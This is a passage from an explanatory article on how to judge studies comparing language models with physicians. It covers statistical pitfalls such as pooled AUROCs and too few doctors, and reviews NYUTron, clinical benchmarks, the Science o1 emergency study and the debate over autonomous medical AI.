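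The three physicians who beat CLMBR-T may therefore be unusually good, or may have had patients whose outcomes were easy to predict. Giving the same 35 physicians a second set of patients would help distinguish these explanations, because skilled physicians would tend to score highly again.

### How pooling can lower the doctors' AUROC

Pooling means combining several doctors' answers and calculating one AUROC, as if a single person had given them all. This can make good doctors look mediocre.

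| | Survivors | Patient who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 10%, 20%, 30% | 40% |
| Doctor B | 50%, 60%, 70% | 80% |

Each doctor gives the highest risk to the patient who dies, so each has an AUROC of 1. Pooling the answers gives two deaths and six survivors, or 12 pairs. B's patient who died got a higher risk than all six survivors. A's patient who died, at 40%, got a higher risk than A's three survivors but a lower risk than B's three. The pooled AUROC is therefore 9/12, or 0.75.

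The loss comes entirely from B giving higher numbers than A. A language model given the same prompt for every question is less likely to have this problem, because all its risk estimates come from one source. Pooling the doctors' estimates can therefore make the model score higher even when each doctor ranks patients as well as the model does.

Pooling can also make doctors look better than they are. Suppose a ward doctor predicts a 5% risk of death for each of 100 patients, and five die. An intensive-care doctor predicts a 50% risk for each of 100 patients, and 50 die. Each doctor gives all their own patients the same risk, so each has an AUROC of 0.5. The pooled AUROC is 0.78, because the intensive-care patients were more likely to die and had higher predicted risks.

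The simplest solution is to calculate an AUROC for each doctor and average the results. That requires each doctor to judge enough patients with and without the outcome. If all the doctors judge the same patients, the evaluator can instead average their risk estimates for each patient, but that measures the group's performance, which is often better than that of its individual members.

The doctors in the high-flow oxygen study each rated a third of the patients, and the researchers drew one curve per group. If one non-specialist used a 4 where another used a 5 for a similar risk, the group's AUROC of 0.66 could be lower than the average of the three doctors' own AUROCs. Separate AUROCs would not have helped much, because each doctor rated so few intubated patients.

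It's less clear how the researchers pooled the 35 physicians' ratings in the study of unplanned admissions. The interval around the physicians' AUROC (0.59 to 0.70) is about as wide as 404 single answers would produce. It would have been much narrower if the researchers had treated a few thousand ratings as separate patients. They may have averaged each patient's ratings first, which distorts the AUROC less than ranking all the ratings together. But if different physicians rated different patients, a patient could still get a high average just because the physicians who rated them tended to give high numbers.

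The average of the 35 individual AUROCs would help settle this. Averaging several physicians' ratings normally improves the ranking, so a pooled AUROC below the individual average would suggest that differences in how physicians used the scale had lowered the pooled figure. If the individual average were 0.69, the midpoint of the individual range, the language models' lead over a typical physician would be 0.05 instead of 0.09.

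### These doctors, or doctors in general

In the invented hospital study, five doctors made correct forecasts for 62, 68, 72, 76 and 82 of 100 patients, and the model made correct forecasts for 80. If these five are the only doctors who make the forecast on that ward, the evaluator can treat them as fixed. The result then applies to these five doctors on future patients, and the evaluator doesn't need to account for uncertainty about other doctors.

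If the hospital wants to know how the model compares with the doctors it will employ next year, the five doctors serve as a random sample of a larger group. Their scores have a standard deviation of 7.6, so the standard error of their mean is 7.6/√5, or 3.4. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, because five scores give only a rough estimate of how much doctors vary. The interval is 72 plus or minus 9.5, or about 62.5 to 81.5.

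That interval includes the model's score of 80, so the average for all such doctors could be as high as the model's score, even on these same 100 patients. An evaluator who used 1.96 would get an interval of 65.3 to 78.7 and wrongly conclude that the model had beaten doctors in general.

Many studies report confidence intervals that leave out the variation between the doctors who read the cases. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer write that when researchers average sensitivity and specificity separately, they almost always calculate the intervals from the number of cases and ignore the number of readers. With fewer than ten readers, differences between them contribute strongly to the uncertainty.

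Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a study that wants to generalise to other readers. With fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed and limiting the conclusion to those readers. They ask researchers to state which populations their conclusions cover, and complain that many don't. The minimum of four applies to readers who perform similarly; Obuchowski (2000) found that four are usually too few when readers differ widely, as the five invented doctors do.

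### Why more patients cannot replace more doctors

The uncertainty in the model's lead comes from the patients, the doctors and the runs together. If every doctor judges every patient, and the score is an average over patients, such as accuracy, the variance of the lead is

*P*/*n* + *D*/*m* + *E*/(*n* × *m*) + *R*/(*n* × *K*),

where *n* is the number of patients, *m* the number of doctors and *K* the number of runs. *P* measures how much the gap between the model and the average doctor varies from patient to patient. *D* is the variance in true accuracy between doctors. *E* is the remaining variation in one doctor's answers about individual patients, and *R* is the noise between runs.

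Suppose that *P* is 0.12, *D* is 0.0048, *E* is 0.10 and *R* is 0.05. These values fit the spread of the five invented doctors, since *D* + *E*/100 is 0.0058, or 7.6 percentage points squared. The table gives the standard error of the model's lead for different study sizes.

| Patients | Doctors | Runs | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 20 | 1 | 4.5 |
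| 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 400 | 20 | 5 | 2.4 |

Increasing the number of patients from 1,000 to 10,000 hardly helps, because *D*/*m* doesn't depend on *n*. With five doctors, that term alone gives a standard error of 3.1 points. Multiplying by 2.78 gives a margin of 8.6 points, which is larger than the model's 8-point lead. So however many patients it included, a study with these five doctors couldn't show that an 8-point lead over them holds for doctors in general. The study with 400 patients and 20 doctors is more precise than the one with 10,000 patients and five doctors, and it needs 8,000 answers from doctors instead of 50,000.

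More doctors can't replace patients either, since *P*/*n* doesn't contain *m*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 8 points with five runs, a study would need roughly these numbers:

| Patients | Doctors needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | no number is enough |
| 200 | 33 |
| 400 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 9 |

The 400-patient study needs the fewest answers, 4,800. The best balance depends on the variances, which an evaluator can estimate by having a few doctors judge some of the development patients.

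Multi-reader multi-case analysis is the standard method for calculating this uncertainty from real data. Radiologists use it to compare two kinds of scan, with each doctor reading every patient's scans of both kinds. Hillis and Schartz describe the Obuchowski–Rockette version:

*θᵢⱼ* = *μ* + *τᵢ* + *Rⱼ* + (*τR*)*ᵢⱼ* + *εᵢⱼ*.

Here *θᵢⱼ* is the AUROC of reader *j* with scan type *i*. It is the sum of an overall level *μ*, the effect of the scan type *τᵢ*, the reader's general ability *Rⱼ*, how much better or worse this reader does with this scan type (*τR*)*ᵢⱼ*, and an error *εᵢⱼ*. The errors are correlated because the readers judged the same patients. A hard set of patients lowers every reader's score, and averaging over more readers doesn't remove this effect.

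A comparison between one model and several doctors can use a simpler version of the same idea. The evaluator calculates the model's lead over each doctor and divides the variance of those leads by the number of doctors. The evaluator then estimates how much the leads would rise or fall together with other patients, for example by leaving out one patient at a time and recalculating, and adds this second variance to the first. In the invented study, the first part is 58/5 = 11.6 and the second is 17. They add up to 28.6, and the square root of that is the standard error of 5.3 points in the table.

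This method also works for AUROCs, unlike the formula with *P*, *D*, *E* and *R*. The method requires a score for each doctor, which is another reason not to pool their answers.

Hillis and Schartz give an example using data from five radiologists who had looked for a tear in the aorta's inner lining on two kinds of scan. They calculated how large a similar study would have to be for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUROC. It would need 170 patients with six radiologists and 213 with five. With three, even 2,000 patients wouldn't be enough. When they treated the radiologists as fixed, the study needed far fewer patients, but its result would apply only to those radiologists.

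### Six physicians against NYUTron

A 2023 study had enough physicians by the four-reader rule but very few patients. It tested NYUTron, a language model that researchers at the hospital group NYU Langone Health trained on 7.25 million of the group's clinical notes. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days, using almost 400,000 labelled discharge notes. Because NYUTron was trained specifically for clinical use, its results provide little evidence about general-purpose models.

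Six physicians and NYUTron used the same 20 discharge notes to predict which patients would return to the hospital. Eleven patients did. The median physician identified 50% of them, and NYUTron identified 82%, or nine patients. Both had a false-alarm rate of 11%, or one of the nine patients who didn't return.

NYUTron led by three or four patients. Against a physician who identified five of the 11, the split most favourable to NYUTron is four patients that only NYUTron got right and none that only the physician got right. Even then, the exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.125. With the variances from the invented study, *P*/*n* for 11 patients corresponds to a standard error of about 10 points, and *D*/*m* for six physicians to about 3. Recruiting 60 physicians would have improved precision much less than adding a few hundred notes.

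The physicians may also have been poorly matched to the task. Three were neurosurgeons, two were neurosurgery residents and one was an intensive-care resident, but the notes came from across the hospital group, whose largest departments include internal medicine, paediatrics, and obstetrics and gynaecology. Neurosurgeons have little practice in judging whether a new mother or a child with asthma will be readmitted within a month. The doctors who discharged these patients might have done better.

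The researchers later ran NYUTron on 29,286 new discharges with the same cut-off, a predicted risk of 7%. It again identified 82% of the patients who returned, but its published figures imply false alarms for about 40% of those who didn't, compared with 11% on the 20 notes. If the true rate was 40%, the chance of at most one false alarm among the nine patients in the small test who didn't return would be about 7%, so the low rate there may have been luck. The later patients may also have been harder to predict, as NYUTron's AUROC fell from 0.84 on the earlier test data to 0.79. No physicians made predictions for the new patients, so nobody knows how they would have compared.

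The researchers described NYUTron only as competitive with a small group of physicians on small samples, which the data support.

### What to publish about the clinicians

The same weaknesses appear in tests of AI outside medicine. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to review the design, execution and reporting of 115 human baselines, the human scores against which researchers compare large AI models. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably, even though claims of "super-human" performance often depend on them. In *Best Practice*, guidance from nine countries and the European Union, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also asks for statistically robust human baselines.

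*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, includes a list of what to report about human baselines that also suits clinical studies. Under the standard, researchers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, which resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. Researchers should also explain their choice of summary score if it is neither the mean nor the same measure as the AI's. If they had no human baseline, they should explain why.

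A clinical study needs to report a few more details, most of which fit in a short paragraph. For example: "We invited all 60 physicians who had worked in the emergency department that year. Of these, 31 agreed, 24 started and 20 finished. Those who finished had a median of nine years' experience, and 14 of them make this prediction at least weekly. Each judged the same 400 patients over six weeks, for $100 an hour." A reader can see that 40 of the 60 physicians are missing from the results and ask whether they would have done as well as the 20 who finished.

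The most useful thing to publish is a table of every doctor's answer for every patient, with names removed, along with the model's answers from each run. If the 35 physicians' ratings were published this way, readers could see how many patients each physician judged and whether pooling had lowered their AUROC. If the original study had treated the doctors as fixed, other researchers could also recalculate the interval, treating them as a random sample.

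## Checking whether a reported win reflects clinical skill

A language model can beat doctors in a well-run study for reasons that have little to do with clinical skill. Clinical skill here means working out from a patient's findings what is wrong or what will happen, in a way that also works for other patients in other hospitals. For each other explanation of a published win, a reader can ask whether the study included a check that could have detected it.

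| Other explanation for the win | Check | Result that counts against clinical skill |
|---|---|---|
| The model relied on something other than the medical findings | Remove or reverse the finding that should matter most | The prediction hardly changes |
| The task rewards consistent weighting of a few variables | Add an established risk score and a small regression | They beat the doctors by as much as the language model does |
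| The patients, records or doctors at one hospital were unusual | Repeat the test at another hospital with new clinicians | The lead disappears |
| The case files contained hindsight | Record the predictions before anyone knows the outcomes | The lead shrinks |

Testing the model on newer cases can also reveal contamination, and testing it on reworded cases can reveal a dependence on phrasing. If a study skipped a check, the problem that check looks for could still explain the reported win.

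### Removing the decisive finding

Before this test, clinicians name the finding that should matter most for each patient. The evaluator deletes that finding or replaces it with its opposite, then runs the model again. For example, pupils that don't react to light are a very bad sign in a patient with bleeding in the brain. Suppose the model gives a 78% risk of death with unreactive pupils and 76% after the evaluator changes the record to reactive pupils. If two runs on the unchanged record also differ by about two points, the change had no measurable effect on the forecast. The model must have based its 78% on something else, perhaps a note that the family had been called in.

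The evaluator should also change an irrelevant detail, such as the day of the week. If changing Tuesday to Thursday moves the forecast by 15 points, the forecast is unreliable, even if it also changes with the pupil findings.

A model's prediction may reasonably stay the same if other findings carry the same information. For example, Bao and colleagues' agent recognised an inflamed pancreas just as well without the scans, probably because the blood tests were enough for the diagnosis. A few doctors should therefore judge the altered records too. If they lower their estimates by 30 points when the pupils react and the model lowers its estimate by two, the model is missing something the doctors consider important.

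### When a small regression also beats the doctors

A logistic regression multiplies each finding by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total, *z*, into a risk:

risk = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

Suppose that, for patients with bleeding in the brain, *z* is −6, plus 0.05 for each year of age, plus 1.5 if the patient needs a drug to maintain blood pressure, plus 2 if the pupils don't react. A 70-year-old who needs the drug and has reactive pupils gets *z* = −1 and a risk of 27%. If the same patient's pupils don't react, *z* is 1 and the risk is 73%. The only medical knowledge in the formula is the choice of three variables and their weights, which researchers fitted to earlier patients.

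Statistical formulas often predict at least as well as experts, as the psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954. They do this without any clinical reasoning. One reason they do well is that they always give the same answer for the same findings, while people don't.

Inconsistency alone can substantially lower a doctor's AUROC. Suppose the formula's totals follow a normal distribution in each group, and the average for patients who die is 1.2 standard deviations above the average for survivors. The formula's AUROC is then 0.80. Now suppose a doctor uses the same findings and gives them the same weights on average, but is more worried on some days than on others. If this random variation is as large as the spread of totals within each group, the doctor's AUROC is only 0.73. A language model that scored 0.80 might also have beaten this doctor because it was more consistent.

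If a study reports an AUROC of 0.70 for the doctors and 0.78 for the language model, how to interpret that lead depends on how well a small regression does on the same patients.

| AUROC of the small regression | What it suggests about the language model's lead of 0.08 |
|---|---|
| 0.79 | Consistent weighting of a few variables could explain all of it |
| 0.74 | Consistent weighting could explain about half |
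| 0.70 | The language model probably used something the regression lacked |

In the first case, a hospital might still want the better forecasts, but it could get them from a formula that costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time.

Two forecasters with equal AUROCs may still be right about different patients, so the evaluator also tests whether the language model's forecasts add information to the small regression. The evaluator uses development patients to fit a second regression that combines the small regression's risk with the language model's, then applies it to the test patients. If the AUROC rises from 0.79 to 0.84, the language model's forecasts contain information that the three variables didn't capture. The evaluator then does the same with the doctors' forecasts. If these raise the AUROC to 0.84 while the language model's leave it at 0.79, the doctors had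 useful information about the patients that was missing from both the small regression and the language model's forecasts, even though they did worse than the language model in the direct comparison.

A regression fitted to hundreds of known outcomes from this hospital's patients has an advantage over a language model, which may have considerable skill even if it scores lower. An established risk score is a fairer comparison in this respect, since other researchers set its weights using other patients, but it may predict poorly for the local ones. A study should include both, along with the rule that predicts the more common outcome for everyone. In the study of unplanned admissions, the trained model outscored both the physicians and the language models, so the language models' win over the physicians is weak evidence of medical reasoning.

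### Why two benchmarks disagree about trained models

Large comparisons of language models with trained clinical models seem to contradict each other. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, which they first posted in November 2024, conclude that language models can't yet beat trained models at clinical prediction. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ClinicRealm*, whose later version includes models released in early 2025, conclude that the best language models now win when the data are clinical notes. These are AUROCs from the two benchmarks:

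| | Death in hospital | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| *ClinicalBench*, billing codes: XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| *ClinicalBench*, billing codes: logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| *ClinicalBench*, billing codes: best general-purpose language model | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| *ClinicRealm*, notes: best trained model (GatorTron) | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| *ClinicRealm*, notes: best general-purpose language model | 0.98 | 0.88 |

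Much of the disagreement arises because the teams tested different language models. The models in the table's *ClinicalBench* rows had 4 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The team couldn't test closed models such as GPT-4 because of the database's rules on data use. *ClinicRealm* included DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

The models also received different information. *ClinicalBench* used hospital codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs, converted to text. A list of codes suits a trained model, which can learn how often each code goes with death, but gives a language model little of the narrative it handles best. Notes favor the general-purpose language model instead. GatorTron, an older and much smaller language model that the team trained further for each task, can process only 512 tokens at a time, while DeepSeek-R1 can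 process 160,000. GatorTron's deficit may therefore be partly due to not receiving all of the notes.

The benchmarks also differed in how much training data they used. For hospital tables, *ClinicRealm* trained some of its comparison models on only ten patients, five with the outcome and five without, and the best language models beat most of them. With the full data, the trained models did better, although the language models could come within 10% of the simpler ones. In *ClinicalBench*, the trained models did better even with 5% of the training data. In both benchmarks, then, trained models were better on tables when they had data from many past patients. *REACT-LLM* found the same in 2025 with more recent language models.

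Neither benchmark cleanly tests forecasting. Hospitals assign billing codes after the stay, so a code can describe something that happened shortly before the patient died. The notes released with MIMIC-IV are discharge summaries and radiology reports, and a discharge summary can mention the death itself. An AUROC of 0.98 for death is high enough to warrant checking what text the models received.

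The language models' readmission scores in *ClinicalBench* are also odd. All nine general-purpose models had an AUROC below 0.5, so they tended to give higher risks to patients who didn't return. This would happen if the data included patients who died in hospital, who looked very ill but could not be readmitted. Llama3-8B had the same F1 score for readmission, 0.136, as a rule that predicts readmission for everyone. Doctors would beat the models by a large margin on such data, but that would also be weak evidence of clinical skill.

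### Another hospital, other doctors and later patients

Suppose a language model outscores the doctors by 8 points at hospital A but only matches them at hospital B. The model may be less accurate on B's records, or B's doctors may be better. Researchers can separate these explanations by asking doctors from each hospital to make predictions for patients from both.

| | Patients from A | Patients from B |
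|---|---|---|
| Language model | 80% | 79% |
| Doctors from A | 72% | 71% |
| Doctors from B | 80% | 79% |

With these results, the model works equally well at both hospitals, and its original lead came from the choice of doctors. If the model had instead scored 71% on B's patients while both groups of doctors did as well as before, the records or the patients at B would be the more likely cause.

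In a prospective test, the evaluator fixes the prompt and the model version, then records both sides' forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. The outcomes therefore can't be in the model's training data or the patients' charts, and the evaluator can't leave out inconvenient patients afterwards. The treating staff shouldn't see the model's forecasts, because acting on them could make them come true. If a lead of 8 points on old records shrinks to 1 point on new patients of the same kind, hindsight or contamination probably produced most of the original lead.

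### The emergency patients in the *Science* study

In a 2026 *Science* study of OpenAI's o1 models, Brodeur and colleagues ran six experiments, five of them on written cases. In most of those five, the doctors' scores came from earlier studies. The abstract mentions a baseline of hundreds of physicians, but the largest group (553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) estimated probabilities for only five cases.

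| Written cases | o1-preview | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 teaching cases in four stages: answers with full marks for explaining the reasoning | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 (attending physicians), 16 of 72 (residents) |
| 5 cases on what to do next: median score | 89% | 34% |
| 6 diagnostic cases: median score | 97% | 74% |

The difference on the six diagnostic cases was not statistically significant. On the 20 teaching cases, o1-preview and the doctors did not differ significantly in listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The model's clearest win on those cases was in explaining its reasoning, where the scoring rewards a well-organised written answer as well as a correct one.

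On 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview listed the right diagnosis in 80% of those published before its training data ended and 74% of the later ones. The percentages imply only about 34 later cases, so the drop could be chance, but the data are also compatible with a 20-point boost from having seen the earlier cases in training.

The sixth experiment used real patients. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes it in more detail. The researchers randomly selected 80 patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston over two weeks and were admitted to a general ward or intensive care. The published analysis covers 76 of them. The newer o1 model, the older GPT-4o and two board-certified specialists in internal medicine read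 the same text from the hospital record at three points, and each listed up to five diagnoses. The table shows how often the list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 51 (67%) | 42 (55%) | 38 (50%) |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72%) | 47 (62%) | 40 (53%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (82%) | 60 (79%) | 53 (70%) |

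The differences were statistically significant at the first two moments but not at admission. The gap was widest at triage for Physician 1 and after the emergency doctor's assessment for Physician 2, although Brodeur and colleagues describe it as widest at triage.

The design rules out several other explanations for the model's win. The cases came from private hospital records, so the model is very unlikely to have seen them in training. Nobody had edited the cases into vignettes, and random selection kept the researchers from picking patients who suited the model. Limiting answers to five diagnoses removed the advantage of a longer answer.

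Blinding also worked well. A computer program and a separate language model turned every answer into a plain ranked list, and a doctor who compared 100 of these with the originals found one error. The two physicians who graded the lists also guessed whether each came from a person or a model. One answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The first grader guessed the source of the remaining 16%, however, and was right about nearly all of them (15% of all lists). Recognizing the source could have affected some grades, but it is unlikely to explain a lead of 12 to 17 points at triage, especially because the two graders had to agree on a final score.

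The choice of doctors is still a serious alternative explanation for o1's lead. Panthagani (2026) points out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* that neither of the two doctors was an emergency physician. Emergency physicians have far more practice at listing diagnoses from a few facts, while specialists in internal medicine usually take over at admission, where o1's lead was smallest. Brodeur told DHI's *AI vs. physicians* (2026) that the scores converged as more information became available. The table fits either explanation, the doctors' specialty or the amount of information. Repeating the test with ten emergency physicians would help decide between them. If that group scored near 67% at triage, it would mean that o1's lead had depended on the specialty of the doctors it was compared with.

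Panthagani also objects to the scoring. An emergency physician who sees a patient with chest pain lists a heart attack before heartburn, even if heartburn is more likely, because missing a heart attack could kill the patient. A list of five diagnoses made this way can be good medicine even if it omits the final diagnosis. Counting how often each side missed a deadly condition would test the skill that matters most at triage. After such criticism, NPR and TechCrunch changed headlines about the study.

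The experiment had no simple baseline either. One could be a fixed list of the five most common causes of each complaint, such as heart failure and pneumonia for breathlessness. Another could be whatever diagnosis the staff had already written down. According to the preprint, the triage data included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later text included the emergency doctor's reasoning and then the admitting team's assessment and plan. Both sides had these passages and could legitimately use them, but this means the scores at the later stages partly measure how well each side used other doctors' conclusions. Repeating the test without those passages would show how much o1 could work out alone.

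The result also may not apply to other groups of patients. All the patients came from one hospital, and all were eventually admitted, which nobody could have known at triage. The same two physicians established each patient's true diagnosis and graded the lists, so any mistake in their reading of a case affected its score. They gave the same grade to only 54% of the lists before resolving their differences. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes that the study doesn't show for which patients the model fails. There were only 25 failures at triage, which is hardly enough to show this.

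Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that emergency decisions often concern urgency and immediate treatment more than the final diagnosis. The preprint claimed "superhuman" performance, but the *Science* version dropped the word. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the result shows the models' diagnostic performance isn't just a product of vignettes, which is a fair reading. The study gives good evidence that o1 made better lists of possible diagnoses from these charts than these two physicians did, but much weaker evidence about emergency physicians. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

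### What the reviews find

Most published comparisons have weaker designs than the *Science* study. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to help sort 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025.

| Type of study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Examination-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
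| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |

Only 19 of the studies with real patient data were prospective randomized trials. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30. With 30 patients and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 86%.

The language models outperformed people in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons. The other 67% can include ties as well as wins for people. How often the models won depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had. A reader who knows only that a model beat "humans" therefore knows little, because the humans may have been students taking an examination or specialists judging real patients. The count also gives a study of 20 cases the same weight as one of 2,000, and covers many tasks other than prediction.

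*Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies with 4,762 cases and at least 193 clinicians, and concluded that the models were still less accurate than the clinicians. Depending on the study, the best model named the right diagnosis first in 25% to 97.8% of cases. A range that wide reflects differences between the studies more than the ability of the models.

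Shan and colleagues rated 20 of the 30 studies as having a high risk of bias, mainly because the diagnoses were already known. Their list of studies also shows that eleven used published case reports for at least some cases, seven had fewer than 30 cases, and three large studies supplied more than half of all cases. Only 18 specified the model version or the date the researchers used it.

Both reviews are poor guides to current models because averages over older models will understate what newer ones can do. The studies that Shan and colleagues reviewed mostly tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the five management cases in the *Science* study, GPT-4's median score was 42% and o1-preview's was 89%. But the weak designs that the reviews describe would be just as misleading with a stronger model.

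### The dispute over AI without doctors

In August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and two colleagues drew a much bolder conclusion from this literature in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argued that AI working alone will probably soon provide better care than doctors, including doctors who use AI, in medicine's cognitive tasks, such as diagnosis and choosing tests. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some of this work by 2030. Ezekiel Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and his co-author Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist.

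According to Medical Economics, they write that when AI is consistently better than people, adding a person to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. For example, a supervising doctor who corrects 40% of the AI's errors but also overturns 10% of its right answers would lower overall accuracy if the AI alone was right more than 80% of the time.

| Right answers by AI alone, of 100 | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Right answers after supervision |
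|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 12 | 7 | 75 |
| 90 | 4 | 9 | 85 |

The same doctor improves a weak system's results and worsens a strong one's, because the strong system leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers that the doctor can wrongly change. The *Science* study provides some support for this. On its six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92%, while doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with ordinary resources. On the five management cases, doctors scored 41% with GPT-4, about the same as GPT-4 alone, and 34% without it. The cases were few and all on paper, but they don't suggest that a doctor and a model together are automatically better than the model alone.

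The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, rejected the conclusion, according to *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 based on *WIRED*'s reporting. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, objected that some of the cited studies were simulations instead of blinded trials, and that some contradicted the paper's claims. He also cited a February *Nature* article reporting that most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from chatbots. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), Whyte insisted that physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them.

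Whyte's objection about evidence is stronger than the appeal to what patients want, because their preferences could change. The argument about supervision applies only where AI alone is consistently better, and few studies could show this for real patients. In the *Science* experiment, nurses and doctors had examined and questioned the patients and written the notes before o1 made any diagnosis. A system without doctors would have to get that information some other way, and the *Nature* result suggests that asking patients to type it in doesn't yet work well.

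Emanuel replied that the article is a forecast for four years from now, when AI should be far more advanced. This is a reasonable answer to critics who cite the failures of current chatbots. But it also means the forecast depends on progress that hasn't happened yet, so a study of today's models can't confirm it.

Other doctors accept more of the premise. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) agrees that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases, but thinks the authors undervalue what physicians offer patients beyond diagnosis and treatment choice. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji (2026) sees medicine's decades of experience with improving the quality of care as a reason for caution.

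Critics also point to financial interests. Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* (2026) notes that Emanuel is a partner in an investment firm with healthcare holdings and that another author, Neal Khosla, runs an AI primary-care company. The American Medical Association has an interest too, since its members' work is at stake. These interests are a good reason to check the cited studies closely, but they don't show which side is right.

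### What a report has to disclose

Readers can apply these checks only if researchers publish enough detail. The most relevant reporting guideline is TRIPOD-LLM, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025. It adapts TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for prediction-model studies, to language models. Its 19 main items and 50 subitems cover details such as the model version, the prompts and settings, and the people who judged the output. Some items apply only to certain designs or tasks.

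Researchers who include a trained clinical model should also follow TRIPOD+AI for that part of the study. In studies of diagnostic accuracy, STARD-AI covers how researchers selected patients and established the true diagnosis. CONSORT-AI applies to randomized trials, and DECIDE-AI applies to the first small tests in live care.

A guideline of this kind governs what researchers write down, and a study can follow every item without including a risk score or a suitable group of doctors. For a claim that a language model beat clinicians, these disclosures would let a reader test the main alternative explanations:

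| Reader's question | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| Could the text have given away the answer? | A complete example case as each side received it, with the time of every entry |
| Would a simple rule have done as well? | Scores for the most common outcome, an established risk score and a small regression on the same patients |
| Did the researchers adjust the test after seeing the results? | The dated plan, the main measure, and the date on which they fixed the prompt and model version |
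| Who decided what was true? | Who established the outcome, what they had read, and whether they also graded the answers |
| For whom does the model fail? | Errors by age, language, diagnosis and severity, with the number of patients in each group |
| Who benefits from the result? | Funding, employment and investments |

Published studies often do not answer such questions. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies. Twelve did not compare the model with experts, 24 lacked blinding, and most asked the model each question only once.

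Privacy rules limit what a hospital can publish. Brodeur and colleagues shared their analysis code and grading rules but not the emergency records, so outsiders can't run another model on the same 76 patients. A hospital that can't release its records could still publish a table with one anonymous row per patient, showing the model's and physicians' grades at every stage. Readers could then see whether o1 and the two physicians had failed on the same patients. The hospital could also run other researchers' baselines on its own computers and release only the scores.
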